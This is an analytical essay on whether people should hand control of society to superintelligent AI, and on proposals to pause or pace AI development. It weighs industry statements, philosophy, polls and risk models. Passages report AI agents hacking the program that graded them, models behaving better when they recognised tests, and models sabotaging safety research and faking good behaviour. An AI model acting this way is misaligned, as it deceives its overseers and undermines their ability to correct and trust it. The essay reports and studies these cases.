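In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that it is common at Anthropic to think people should let superintelligent AI take over some of their decisions. Her unnamed sources said some employees expected people to hand over authority safely and thought that in many cases they should. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

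Mills also mentioned an old company slide that came out in a lawsuit and contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". This is weak evidence of a plan. In Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the slide with the phrase in brackets, inside a question about what the company's vision for a better world should be. Lovely attributes it to Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and wants to know whether Kaplan still holds the view.

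Amodei called the suggestion "absurd" the same day, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that one ruler decides faster and better than a quarrelsome democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He believes the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

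Amodei's argument would apply even if the AI ruled well, unlike many warnings about AI. But it relies heavily on comparing the AI to a dictator, and most people oppose dictators largely because they steal, jail their critics and surround themselves with flatterers. A well-aligned AI might do none of this. Someone who judges governments only by their results could reject every human autocrat and still accept the AI, so the argument persuades only people who value governing themselves for its own sake.

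Amodei distinguished government by AI from AI that does larger tasks on its own, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He has mixed views on the second. He wrote that it could save many lives, but that people could also lose their jobs too quickly and may prefer to keep some activities for themselves even if AI does them better.

Most of his earlier remarks fit this distinction. In February he said society would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less well. It describes a possible economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. He added that the AI's criteria could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is still a large part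 of politics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* points out that his reply did not address the earlier remarks.

Others at the top of the industry also rejected a handover:

- Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, disavowed the silent consensus.
- Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November, after an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".
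- Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch".
- Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

The rivals could make their statements without giving anything up. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused some of them of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. Amodei also had a commercial interest to protect, since Anthropic's shares had begun trading a week earlier.

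It is much less clear how many people in AI want a handover than what their leaders say about it. Ball told Axios that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that people who hold it do not always think it is good. Many of them may be predicting an outcome they dislike. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with higher support inside the companies. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports one too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers the industry closely in his newsletter thezvi, finds Amodei's denial consistent with every public statement of his that he knows of. The public record supports Mowshowitz on what Amodei advocates, but it does not establish what Anthropic's employees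 want.

### "The Plan is No Plan"

Mowshowitz writes that most AI companies and their leaders know people hate the idea of a handover but have nothing better to offer. In his account, they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps with the help of wiser AI systems, will work out the rest. He thinks every alternative he has seen either involves something worse or would soon fail. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence.

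The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports on an essay by Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs. In it, he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as they are in every field. He thinks it is lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and only needs to be safe. He wants the whole industry to leave its "default path", but he does not say whether Meta is on it.

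Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has a more definite proposal, which is that people use trusted AI systems to monitor the others. The trusted systems would have to stay far enough ahead to keep any misaligned system too weak to endanger the world. Barak says that on the current path this will fail and people will quickly lose control. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but notes that it would require a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

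An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" gave a reason why opposition to a handover may not last. He thinks the best predictor of any organisation's success in recent decades has been how much it bet on the coming world of machines. Whatever its original goal, an organisation in his view ends up hastening that world and committing more of itself to it. If he is right, a company could sincerely oppose a handover and still bring one about.

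Mowshowitz's challenge does not prove that a workable plan is impossible, and somebody may yet find one. Even if nobody has a plan, it doesn't follow that people should hand over control, because the lack of one is an equally good reason to delay building a machine that nobody knows how to control.

### The best case for AI rule

The argument for handing control to AI usually starts with a single task. If statistics show that self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, people should drive less. Lovely concedes that if robot surgeons always do better than human ones, it could become unethical to let a person operate when a robot is available. If AI outperforms people in one field after another, letting humans run society might eventually seem reckless.

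Human governments also set a low standard for an AI to beat. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests for fear of disappointing their superiors. The state took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved. An AI that measured the harvest itself and had no career to protect would not have made that mistake. It also could not take a bribe and would not need to start a war to win an election.

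However, the argument from cars and surgeons works only where people agree on what counts as success. Patients want to survive their operations, so a hospital can compare death rates. No such comparison can show how much to tax inheritance, or whether doctors should be allowed to help a dying patient end her life. People disagree about these questions partly because they want different things, so more accurate predictions of the consequences would not remove the disagreement. An AI could learn what everyone wants and look for the fairest compromise, but somebody would first have to decide whose wishes count and how much.

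Many people in the industry picture good AI rule through the work of the Scottish novelist Iain Banks. Lovely notes that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei have all cited his Culture novels as a guiding vision. The Culture is a rich interstellar society without poverty or compulsory work. Its humans live for centuries and do almost anything they please. Artificial intelligences called Minds, which are witty and mostly kind, make the major decisions.

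Banks, a socialist, meant the Culture as a utopia, but he also gave readers reasons for doubt. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a bored champion travels to a cruel empire to compete in the game by which it chooses its ruler. A machine has blackmailed him into going, and he doesn't know that the Minds are using him to bring the empire down. Their cause is good, but they still manipulate him to achieve it. But people can leave the Culture. In another of the novels, a large group breaks away because it opposes the Culture's decision to go to war, and the Culture lets it go. For readers who would happily live there, that freedom may be a larger part of the appeal than they notice.

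### Delegating a task and giving up the power to take it back

People already leave important decisions to experts whose work they could not do themselves. In many countries, parliament lets an independent central bank set interest rates. But parliament keeps the power to take that decision back, because it can change the bank's instructions or abolish the bank.

The same difference applies to AI:

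| Activity | People delegate it | People give up control of it |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | A robot operates, but the patient can refuse and the hospital can remove the robot | An AI decides who has surgery, and nobody can overrule it |
| Interest rates | An AI sets the rate, and parliament can replace it | The AI also sets its own instructions |
| Making laws | An AI drafts a bill, and elected members vote on it | An AI passes laws and decides whether elections take place |
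| AI research | AI runs experiments that people understand, and people approve each new model | AI builds successors that nobody else understands |

A parliament might have the right to take a decision back from AI but have nobody left who could do the work, like the minister who could legally switch off the AI systems running her country's grid. It would also need some reports from sources other than the system under review. A government that wanted to keep this power would have to practise using it, as hospitals test their emergency generators. For example, it might run the tax office without AI for a week each year to see what fails.

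AI research is the hardest case for Amodei's distinction between doing tasks and governing. Building a new model is a task, but if people no longer understand how their AI systems work, they may be unable to take back control of anything else they have handed over. Amodei accepts that using AI to build AI may need limits, but he has not said where they should be. Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision. It told investors that Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

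### A kind master

A slave in ancient Rome might have a master who never beat him and who let him run a shop and keep most of the profits. He might go years without anyone interfering with him. He was still a slave, because his master could end the arrangement at any time.

The philosopher Philip Pettit revived this Roman idea in *Republicanism* (1997). He argued that freedom is non-domination, which requires more than being left alone. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests and opinions. By this definition, the slave with the kind master is not free, and neither was a Victorian wife whose husband indulged her but could lawfully stop.

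People under a benevolent AI would be in a similar position. They might never receive an unwelcome order, but everything they had would depend on the AI's continued goodwill. Objecting to this dependence is a more precise version of Amodei's complaint about autocracy, and a pleasant life would not answer it because the dependence would remain.

A defender of AI rule can reply that a master's kindness may change, whereas engineers might fix an AI's values so firmly that it could not stop caring about people. On this view, the AI's power would not be arbitrary, because its design would force it to respect people's interests. But a constitution restrains a government because judges, voters and rival politicians can enforce it from outside. An AI's built-in values are more like the good character of an unusually reliable master. People might have excellent reason to rely on those values, but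 would have no remedy if the values turned out to be wrong.

Philosophers such as Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter doubt that the master's unused power matters in itself. They think people lose freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to stop them from doing things. If an AI were almost certain never to interfere, people would lose almost no freedom under it. On this view, the objection is a worry about reliability, and enough evidence could remove it. Pettit thinks no amount of evidence could, because the slave is unfree even if everyone knows that his master will stay kind. I see no neutral way to settle this, but readers can ask themselves whether they would mind being that slave.

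Many people are also now under the power of someone worse than a good AI ruler, such as a violent husband, a corrupt police officer or a dictator. An AI that stopped such abusers would free billions of people from them, which would be an enormous gain even if everyone were then under the AI's power. But AI systems could protect people just as well without ruling them, under laws that people had made and could change.

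### A choice that people could not undo

Elections let voters correct their bad choices. Suppose an AI government has a 1% chance each year of going wrong, because its values drift or it meets a situation nobody foresaw. If people can replace it within five years, they will live under bad government about 5% of the time. If they can never replace it, it has an even chance of going wrong within 70 years, and they will live under bad government from then on.

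Greater reliability delays the problem without removing it. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of failure reaches 50% after about 700 years, half the lifespan that Bostrom thinks superintelligence could give people. An irreversible handover would therefore require far greater reliability than people expect of a government they can dismiss.

Supporters of a handover can answer that human rule has irreversible dangers too. Nobody could undo a nuclear war, and a dictator with AI police might never lose power. If human government carried a higher risk of permanent disaster than AI government, refusing the handover would be reckless. This argument is serious, but it best supports handing over specific tasks that help prevent disaster, such as detecting engineered viruses. It does not justify letting an AI decide about schools or inheritance, where human mistakes are easier to correct.

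The AI might also promise a vote every ten years on whether it should stay in control. The promise would matter only if people could vote the AI out when it wanted to stay. An AI that wrote the news, advised every voter and ran the police could win every vote even if the count were honest.

### Skills and purpose

The power to take decisions back also depends on people knowing how to make them. Democratic government is partly a skill, which people learn by sitting on juries, running local councils and losing arguments. After two generations of good AI rule, perhaps nobody alive would have done any of these things. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people often followed a chatbot's wrong answers, which suggests that judgement can slip even in a short session, though not that it disappears over a lifetime.

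Schools could teach these skills as they teach music, and towns could leave some real decisions to people as practice. The practice would have to matter, because people learn little from practising a skill they know they will never use.

Another worry is that people could lose their sense of purpose even if they kept their skills. A doctor finds meaning in her work partly because patients need her. If a machine always did better, she could keep practising only by giving them worse care. Teslo told The New York Times that AI reverses Silicon Valley's founding myth because it is the first technology whose stated goal is to reduce human agency.

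Chess is the standard counterexample to the idea that people lose interest in an activity once machines do it better. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and more people play now than then. People also raise children, fall in love and climb mountains without being the best at any of it. The experience of retired people suggests that losing the need to work would not ruin most people's lives. But retired people still vote, and some sit in parliament. Enjoyable pastimes like chess are a poor substitute for having a say in whether one's country goes to war.

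### Who could agree to it

A handover, like a launch of superintelligence, would bind people who had not agreed to it. Lovely sees some merit in giving machines control where they get people more of what everyone prefers. But he objects to a small group of technologists making that permanent choice for the whole world.

He thinks the companies have already made part of it. A legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build such a technology at all, and nobody has voted on that. Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans for suggestions about the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to do with the answers. In September, Amodei told CBS that he could imagine a combination of democratic governments overseeing the technology, and said this would take years. Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, in which case it would arrive before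 that oversight was in place.

People who oppose a public vote on AI usually point out that nobody voted for electricity or the internet either. It would be strange to require a referendum for every invention, and voters can regulate most inventions later. The case for skipping a vote is much weaker for a technology that might end voters' ability to regulate it.

Two arguments about liberty count against permanently handing control to AI, no matter how large a majority votes for it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that gave them the right to choose. Rousseau had argued earlier that even someone who could give away his own liberty could not give away his children's. Neither argument applies to a handover that each generation could end, and a country might reasonably vote for that.

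Keeping humans in charge leaves open which humans would rule. According to The Harvard Salient, Ball was open to restricting knowledge of advanced AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The student magazine replied that this could amount to a monopoly run at everyone else's expense, and that people might come to prefer AI rulers, who would at least be competent. The principle of non-domination counts against both kinds of rule, because people who must rely on the kindness of a company that controls superintelligence are no freer than if they had to rely on the AI's.

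### Whether people could upgrade themselves to keep up

Musk has said for more than a decade that superintelligence would leave humans "like pet Labradors". The comparison illustrates the hardest case well, because a Labrador may be happy, healthy and loved but still have no say in whether its owner moves house or has it neutered.

He does not want people to accept this. Musk has backed technology to connect brains to computers so that humans could keep an advantage. His company Neuralink has implanted chips that let paralysed people move a cursor by thinking. This is valuable but very far from matching a superintelligence. Other possible routes include drugs, genetic changes and copies of human brains that run on computers.

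Enhancement is attractive because people could go on governing, with better minds, and would not have to choose between stopping AI and obeying it. But in Ball's example, the human competitors already have AI to help them and still lose. If an AI makes decisions 1,000 times as fast as a person, and an implant makes her ten times as fast as before, the AI is still 100 times as fast as she is, and a company would still gain by leaving her out. In chess, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone for some years, until the programs improved so much that the human had little to add.

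Someone could close the gap by letting the machine part of her mind do nearly all the thinking, but it would then be doubtful how far *she* was in charge. If the biological part only approved what the machine part had worked out, she would have handed over control within her own mind.

The first people to receive powerful enhancements could use them to gain wealth and political office before others caught up, which would leave everyone else subordinate to them. To keep ordinary people in power, enhancement would need to be cheap and widespread, and to advance about as fast as AI. No existing method is close to meeting these conditions.

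Ball prefers to leave people as they are and build AI that expands what they can do and helps them ask "new and bolder questions". People would not need surgery, but they would still face competition from systems that can ask the questions without them.

### What the public wants

Polls show that Americans are wary of AI, though pollsters have mostly asked about its risks and its speed. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Most accepted a role for AI in developing medicines, but 73% wanted it to play no part in advising people about their faith in God.

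The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted development to continue quickly without regulation. A benevolent AI that nobody could overrule would not meet the condition of being controllable, but the 64% also includes people who would not accept superhuman AI under any conditions.

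An AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, also found that 21% of American adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. A voter can want slower progress and still ask a chatbot about a candidate, because she is delegating some of her reading but still deciding how to vote.

A 2021 survey by IE University in Spain came closer to the question of AI rule and got a very different answer. It asked people in several countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. In Europe 51% were in favour, including about two-thirds of Spaniards, while about two-thirds of people in Britain were against. Many respondents were probably expressing a low opinion of their politicians, and the proposal would leave the other members in place. Still, the result is a reason to doubt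 Lovely's claim that no public would choose to be replaced.

None of these polls asked people whether they would accept an AI that governed well if they could never remove it. A good survey would ask half its sample that question and ask the other half about the same AI with a right to dismiss it after five years. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much people value being able to take back control.

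### The Pope and the book of Genesis

Religious leaders have objected to AI for reasons that do not depend on how well it performs. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) asks people to put the common good ahead of their incentives, and emphasizes access to good jobs and an end to war. Mowshowitz complains in *AI #170* that the encyclical does not discuss artificial general intelligence or human extinction. It therefore does not consider the case where the Pope's two concerns would conflict because machines bring peace but make human work unnecessary.

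Mowshowitz first read the encyclical as a call for laws, but later learned from others that the Pope thinks individuals can choose not to follow their incentives. Ball's company is a hard case for that belief. An owner who kept her human managers out of conscience would lose customers to competitors who didn't, so she would save few jobs unless they kept theirs too. An appeal to conscience may do more good among voters, who can impose the same rule on every company.

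Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible 2028 presidential candidate, made a shorter argument in an Axios interview that Mills quotes. He said God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Believers may well agree, but the biblical verse leaves open how much of that dominion people may delegate.

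## The case for slowing or stopping, and how much safety a delay buys

People who want to keep the power to govern themselves, or want more time to decide whether to give it up, have a reason to slow AI down. But delay also postpones whatever cures and wealth AI would bring. Whether delay is worthwhile depends largely on how much danger each year of it removes, which nobody has measured.

### The warnings of September 2026

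In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. One employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned, and his post about resigning brought such fears to a much wider audience, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Days after the researchers' warning, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his alarm in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage,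 though he gives no probability. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that month, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He called these personal judgements, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he told Patel in November that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. The two statements are compatible because, measured by ratio, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%.

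Christiano says he has no mathematical model behind such numbers and no similar past events to compare with. He relies on signs that AI is becoming more capable and that it misbehaves. Infobae reports, for example, that on one set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, AI did fewer than 2% acceptably a year ago and does around 40% now. Going from such evidence to "15%" is a matter of judgement. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, uses 75% for a future in which companies develop AI at full speed, while surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%.

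Some of the people warning about AI also have something to gain. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei's essay appeared, and safety organisations raise money more easily when the danger seems urgent. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the open letter that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed in 2026, because they asked for tools that could slow their own employers. The letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of limiting the pace of automated AI research, but does not ask for a slowdown now.

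### A ban until someone can make superintelligence safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to ban the development of superintelligence. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can currently choose an AI's goals. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system scores well in training, but they cannot read its goals from those numbers. Natural selection also shaped human preferences indirectly, by favouring people who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories.

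A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have little use for humans and could defeat them. Engineers usually improve a technology by studying its failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence to study it. The safety methods would therefore have to work the first time, on a system more powerful than any researchers had been able to test.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which powerful chips may operate only where inspectors can monitor them. They would set the threshold for monitoring very low, at about eight of the best chips of 2024, and would outlaw research into more efficient AI methods. Governments would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre if diplomacy failed.

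The case for a complete ban depends on the claim that what researchers learn from weaker systems will fail when applied to superintelligence. If those lessons do carry over, people could gradually make superintelligence safe, and a ban would give up large benefits for little added safety. The case does not require an exact probability of disaster, because building a technology that nobody knows how to control would be reckless at a risk of 10% as well as at 90%.

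A ban also needs a condition for ending it. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 proposes that a ban end only when there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Scientists may never reach such agreement, so the ban could last indefinitely. Supporters of a ban would accept that, but people waiting for a cure might not.

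### A slowdown while people can still brake

Christiano is less certain that disaster would follow, but he also wants to slow down now. In the 2026 Hinton Lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he estimates that the chance of a takeover would be about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the actual chance will be much lower, because he does not expect them to go that fast.

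Acting early matters because slowing down may become harder later. Christiano thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the present pace. If a company finished a dangerous system and held it back for safety work, spies might steal it. The company would then face a rival with the same system and perhaps fewer scruples, so its pause would have made matters worse. The company would also have to notice the danger in time, and Christiano doubts that companies' methods of assessing risk are good enough for that.

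He therefore wants companies to improve their security, oversight and risk management before they build systems that would require an emergency stop. In Mowshowitz's summary, the leading companies would pause improvements to their algorithms until security and alignment are ready. People could keep using existing models in the meantime.

The case for a slowdown requires only that good safeguards take time to build and that AI may soon need them, while the case for a ban requires alignment to be nearly impossible. But without an agreed standard for when the safeguards are ready, a slowdown could become an indefinite ban, or end as soon as a company became impatient.

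### Pacing by companies and governments

Amodei rejects a pause and proposes pacing, in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. His September essay sets out three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

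Amodei thinks extra time has become much more valuable than it was in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them for such behaviour would have taught researchers almost nothing. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

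*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the general pace of AI and its ability to improve itself. To limit self-improvement, it suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

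Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei does not explain the third reason. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every country. If so, Amodei's real objection is to pausing alone.

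Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees about how much time is necessary. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants an early pause in AI research and then a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, the group would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Anthropic itself wrote on its alignment research blog in 2025 that solving alignment definitively could easily take many years.

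In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommend preparing the means to slow AI without yet deciding to use them. They favour measures that would have few drawbacks if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

### Speeding up the defences

Besides slowing AI, people can gain time by developing protective technologies faster. Bostrom proposed in 2002 delaying dangerous technologies and advancing protective ones. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, revived the idea in 2023 as "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". He wants faster progress on vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge information. He also wants to avoid giving one government or company control over everyone's safety.

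Of the proposals, building better defences comes closest to satisfying both sides. Accelerationists can support better vaccines, and cleaner air benefits a city even if no AI disaster ever threatens it. Better defences would also make a slowdown more useful, because society would be safer when the slowdown ended.

However, many technologies help attackers as well as defenders. An AI that finds faults in software can repair a hospital's computers or break into them. Buterin's examples also protect people better against human criminals than against a superintelligence, which might find a weakness that nobody had thought to defend. He accepted this limit in 2025, when he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

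### How much risk a year of delay removes

In Bostrom's timing models, a pause is worthwhile only if safety research reduces risk quickly enough. By Matthew Barnett's way of counting lives, a year of delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. If the risk starts at 50%, the delay must remove 1.5% of it. If it starts at 10%, the delay must remove 7.5%, and at 1%, 75%. People who agree on what share of the risk safety research would remove in a year can still disagree about a pause because they start from different estimates of the risk.

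Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what regulators can promise when they do not know how productive safety research is. An AI company in his model divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The chance of catastrophe at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best AI model. h is the danger of having a model that capable, which accumulates every month, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. If people went more slowly but learned nothing, they would take the same dangerous steps and live with dangerous models for longer. Under these assumptions, delay reduces risk only through what people learn.

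As in his model of three racing companies, Gan assumes that development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project, which supplied these numbers, estimates that strict safety rules would lower the risk to about 40%. Gan models those rules as a one-year pause at the start. For the pause to lower the risk that much, each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later danger, or 64% over a year.

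Other rates put into his equation give very different results for the same one-year pause:

| Later danger removed by each month of safety research | Risk after the pause, if it was 75% | Risk after the pause, if it was 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 10.2% |
| 2.1% | 67% | 8.0% |
| 4.2% | 57% | 6.2% |
| 8.3% | 40% | 3.8% |
| 15.8% | 17% | 1.4% |

If the risk is 10%, the pause reaches Barnett's break-even point when each month removes about 0.9% of the danger. That is a low threshold, about a ninth of the 8.3% Gan uses. But the 8.3% comes from the forecasters' judgement of what a pause would achieve, so it isn't evidence that their judgement is right.

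Gan then asks whether a regulator can keep danger below a ceiling without delaying any advance by more than a year, a limit meant to stop a rival from catching up. He sets the ceiling at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and together they would take about 17 months.

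The deadline allows 30 months, but the company also has to develop the AI in that time. No policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is 69% as productive, one policy that works is to do only safety research for a year and then follow the full-speed schedule. Because computing power keeps growing, the schedule then takes an eighth of the company's chips instead of half, and the company can use the rest for more safety research. Customers get no computing power until the schedule is complete.

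At that 69%, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss needs only seven and a half months of safety research at the start, and customers lose 4.1%. A lower estimate of the full-speed risk does not change the 57% or the 69%, because Gan lowers the ceiling too. Both figures depend much more on whether knowledge from early models still protects people from later ones. If that knowledge loses its value, both promises become harder to keep.

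Three-quarters of the full-speed danger falls in the last three months, so waiting at the start adds little risk, which favours an early pause. But if researchers learn far more from advanced models, as Bostrom expects, they could learn more during a later pause. A later pause would still come too late for any danger that had already exceeded the ceiling.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

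In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study what kind of rule a government should use to control the pace of AI, without settling how fast that pace should be. In their model, a technology is either good or bad, and nobody is sure which. People learn about it both by using it more, which is risky because they can't undo the expansion, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company developing the technology may know more about it than the government does. The company also either cares too little about harm to others or stands to gain more than society does if the technology succeeds.

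The best rule in this model is a cap on how far the company may expand by each date, which the government raises or leaves in place as evidence comes in. Of all the rules considered, including taxes, this one gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however biased it is. It is also the only such rule that the government would never have a reason to abandon later. A company with this bias is more eager to expand than society is, so if it goes slower than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution.

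The result holds if waiting also gives researchers time to make the technology safer. But it guarantees only what the government could achieve by steering the technology itself, which depends on the government's information. A regulator that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one would set a poor limit on the pace of development. This is a strong argument for embedded evaluators, whatever pace one prefers.

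### Why six weeks of delay became two or three days

Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted this and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

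The AI Futures Project calculates that the postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is so short mainly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff and existing models can keep writing code, running experiments and finding better methods, and the January training run can use whatever they discover.

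Anthropic is also testing a 14-day version of Amodei's waiting period, with an exception for safety research. This delays progress more because it applies to every new frontier model, so the effects accumulate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, made similar calculations with the AI Futures Project's model:

| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
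|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Even the longer wait adds only months of delay, because companies keep doing research with their previous model, which is nearly as good. Amodei's argument relies on an extra year or two, which his waiting period would not provide unless the agency made it much longer. At Gan's assumed rate of safety progress, a 126-day pause at the start would lower a 75% risk to about 62%. A delay of two or three days would remove less than 1% of the later danger.

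These calculations leave out part of the benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a security hole or a fault in how it trains its next model, that model will be safer even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

### Whether AI would become safer through use

Accelerationists such as Barnett reply that people will learn to make AI safe by using it, just as they made planes safe by flying them. The history of AI partly supports this. Amodei agrees that researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023, and the attack on Hugging Face revealed a serious fault without killing anyone.

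But this kind of learning works only if people survive the failures and the repairs carry over to the next version. When engineers strengthen a wing, it stays strong on routes nobody has flown. Alignment researchers have tested whether safety training is as dependable, with mixed results.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to deceive people or secretly break rules. The rate of such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests, many of them unlike the training. That is good evidence that safety training can carry over to new situations. However, the models often recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so the improvement in ordinary use may be smaller.

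A clearer failure came in November 2025, when Anthropic found that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. Ordinary safety training made them behave well in conversations, but they still misbehaved when working as agents. More varied training helped. So did telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, which stopped them from connecting cheating with other bad behaviour.

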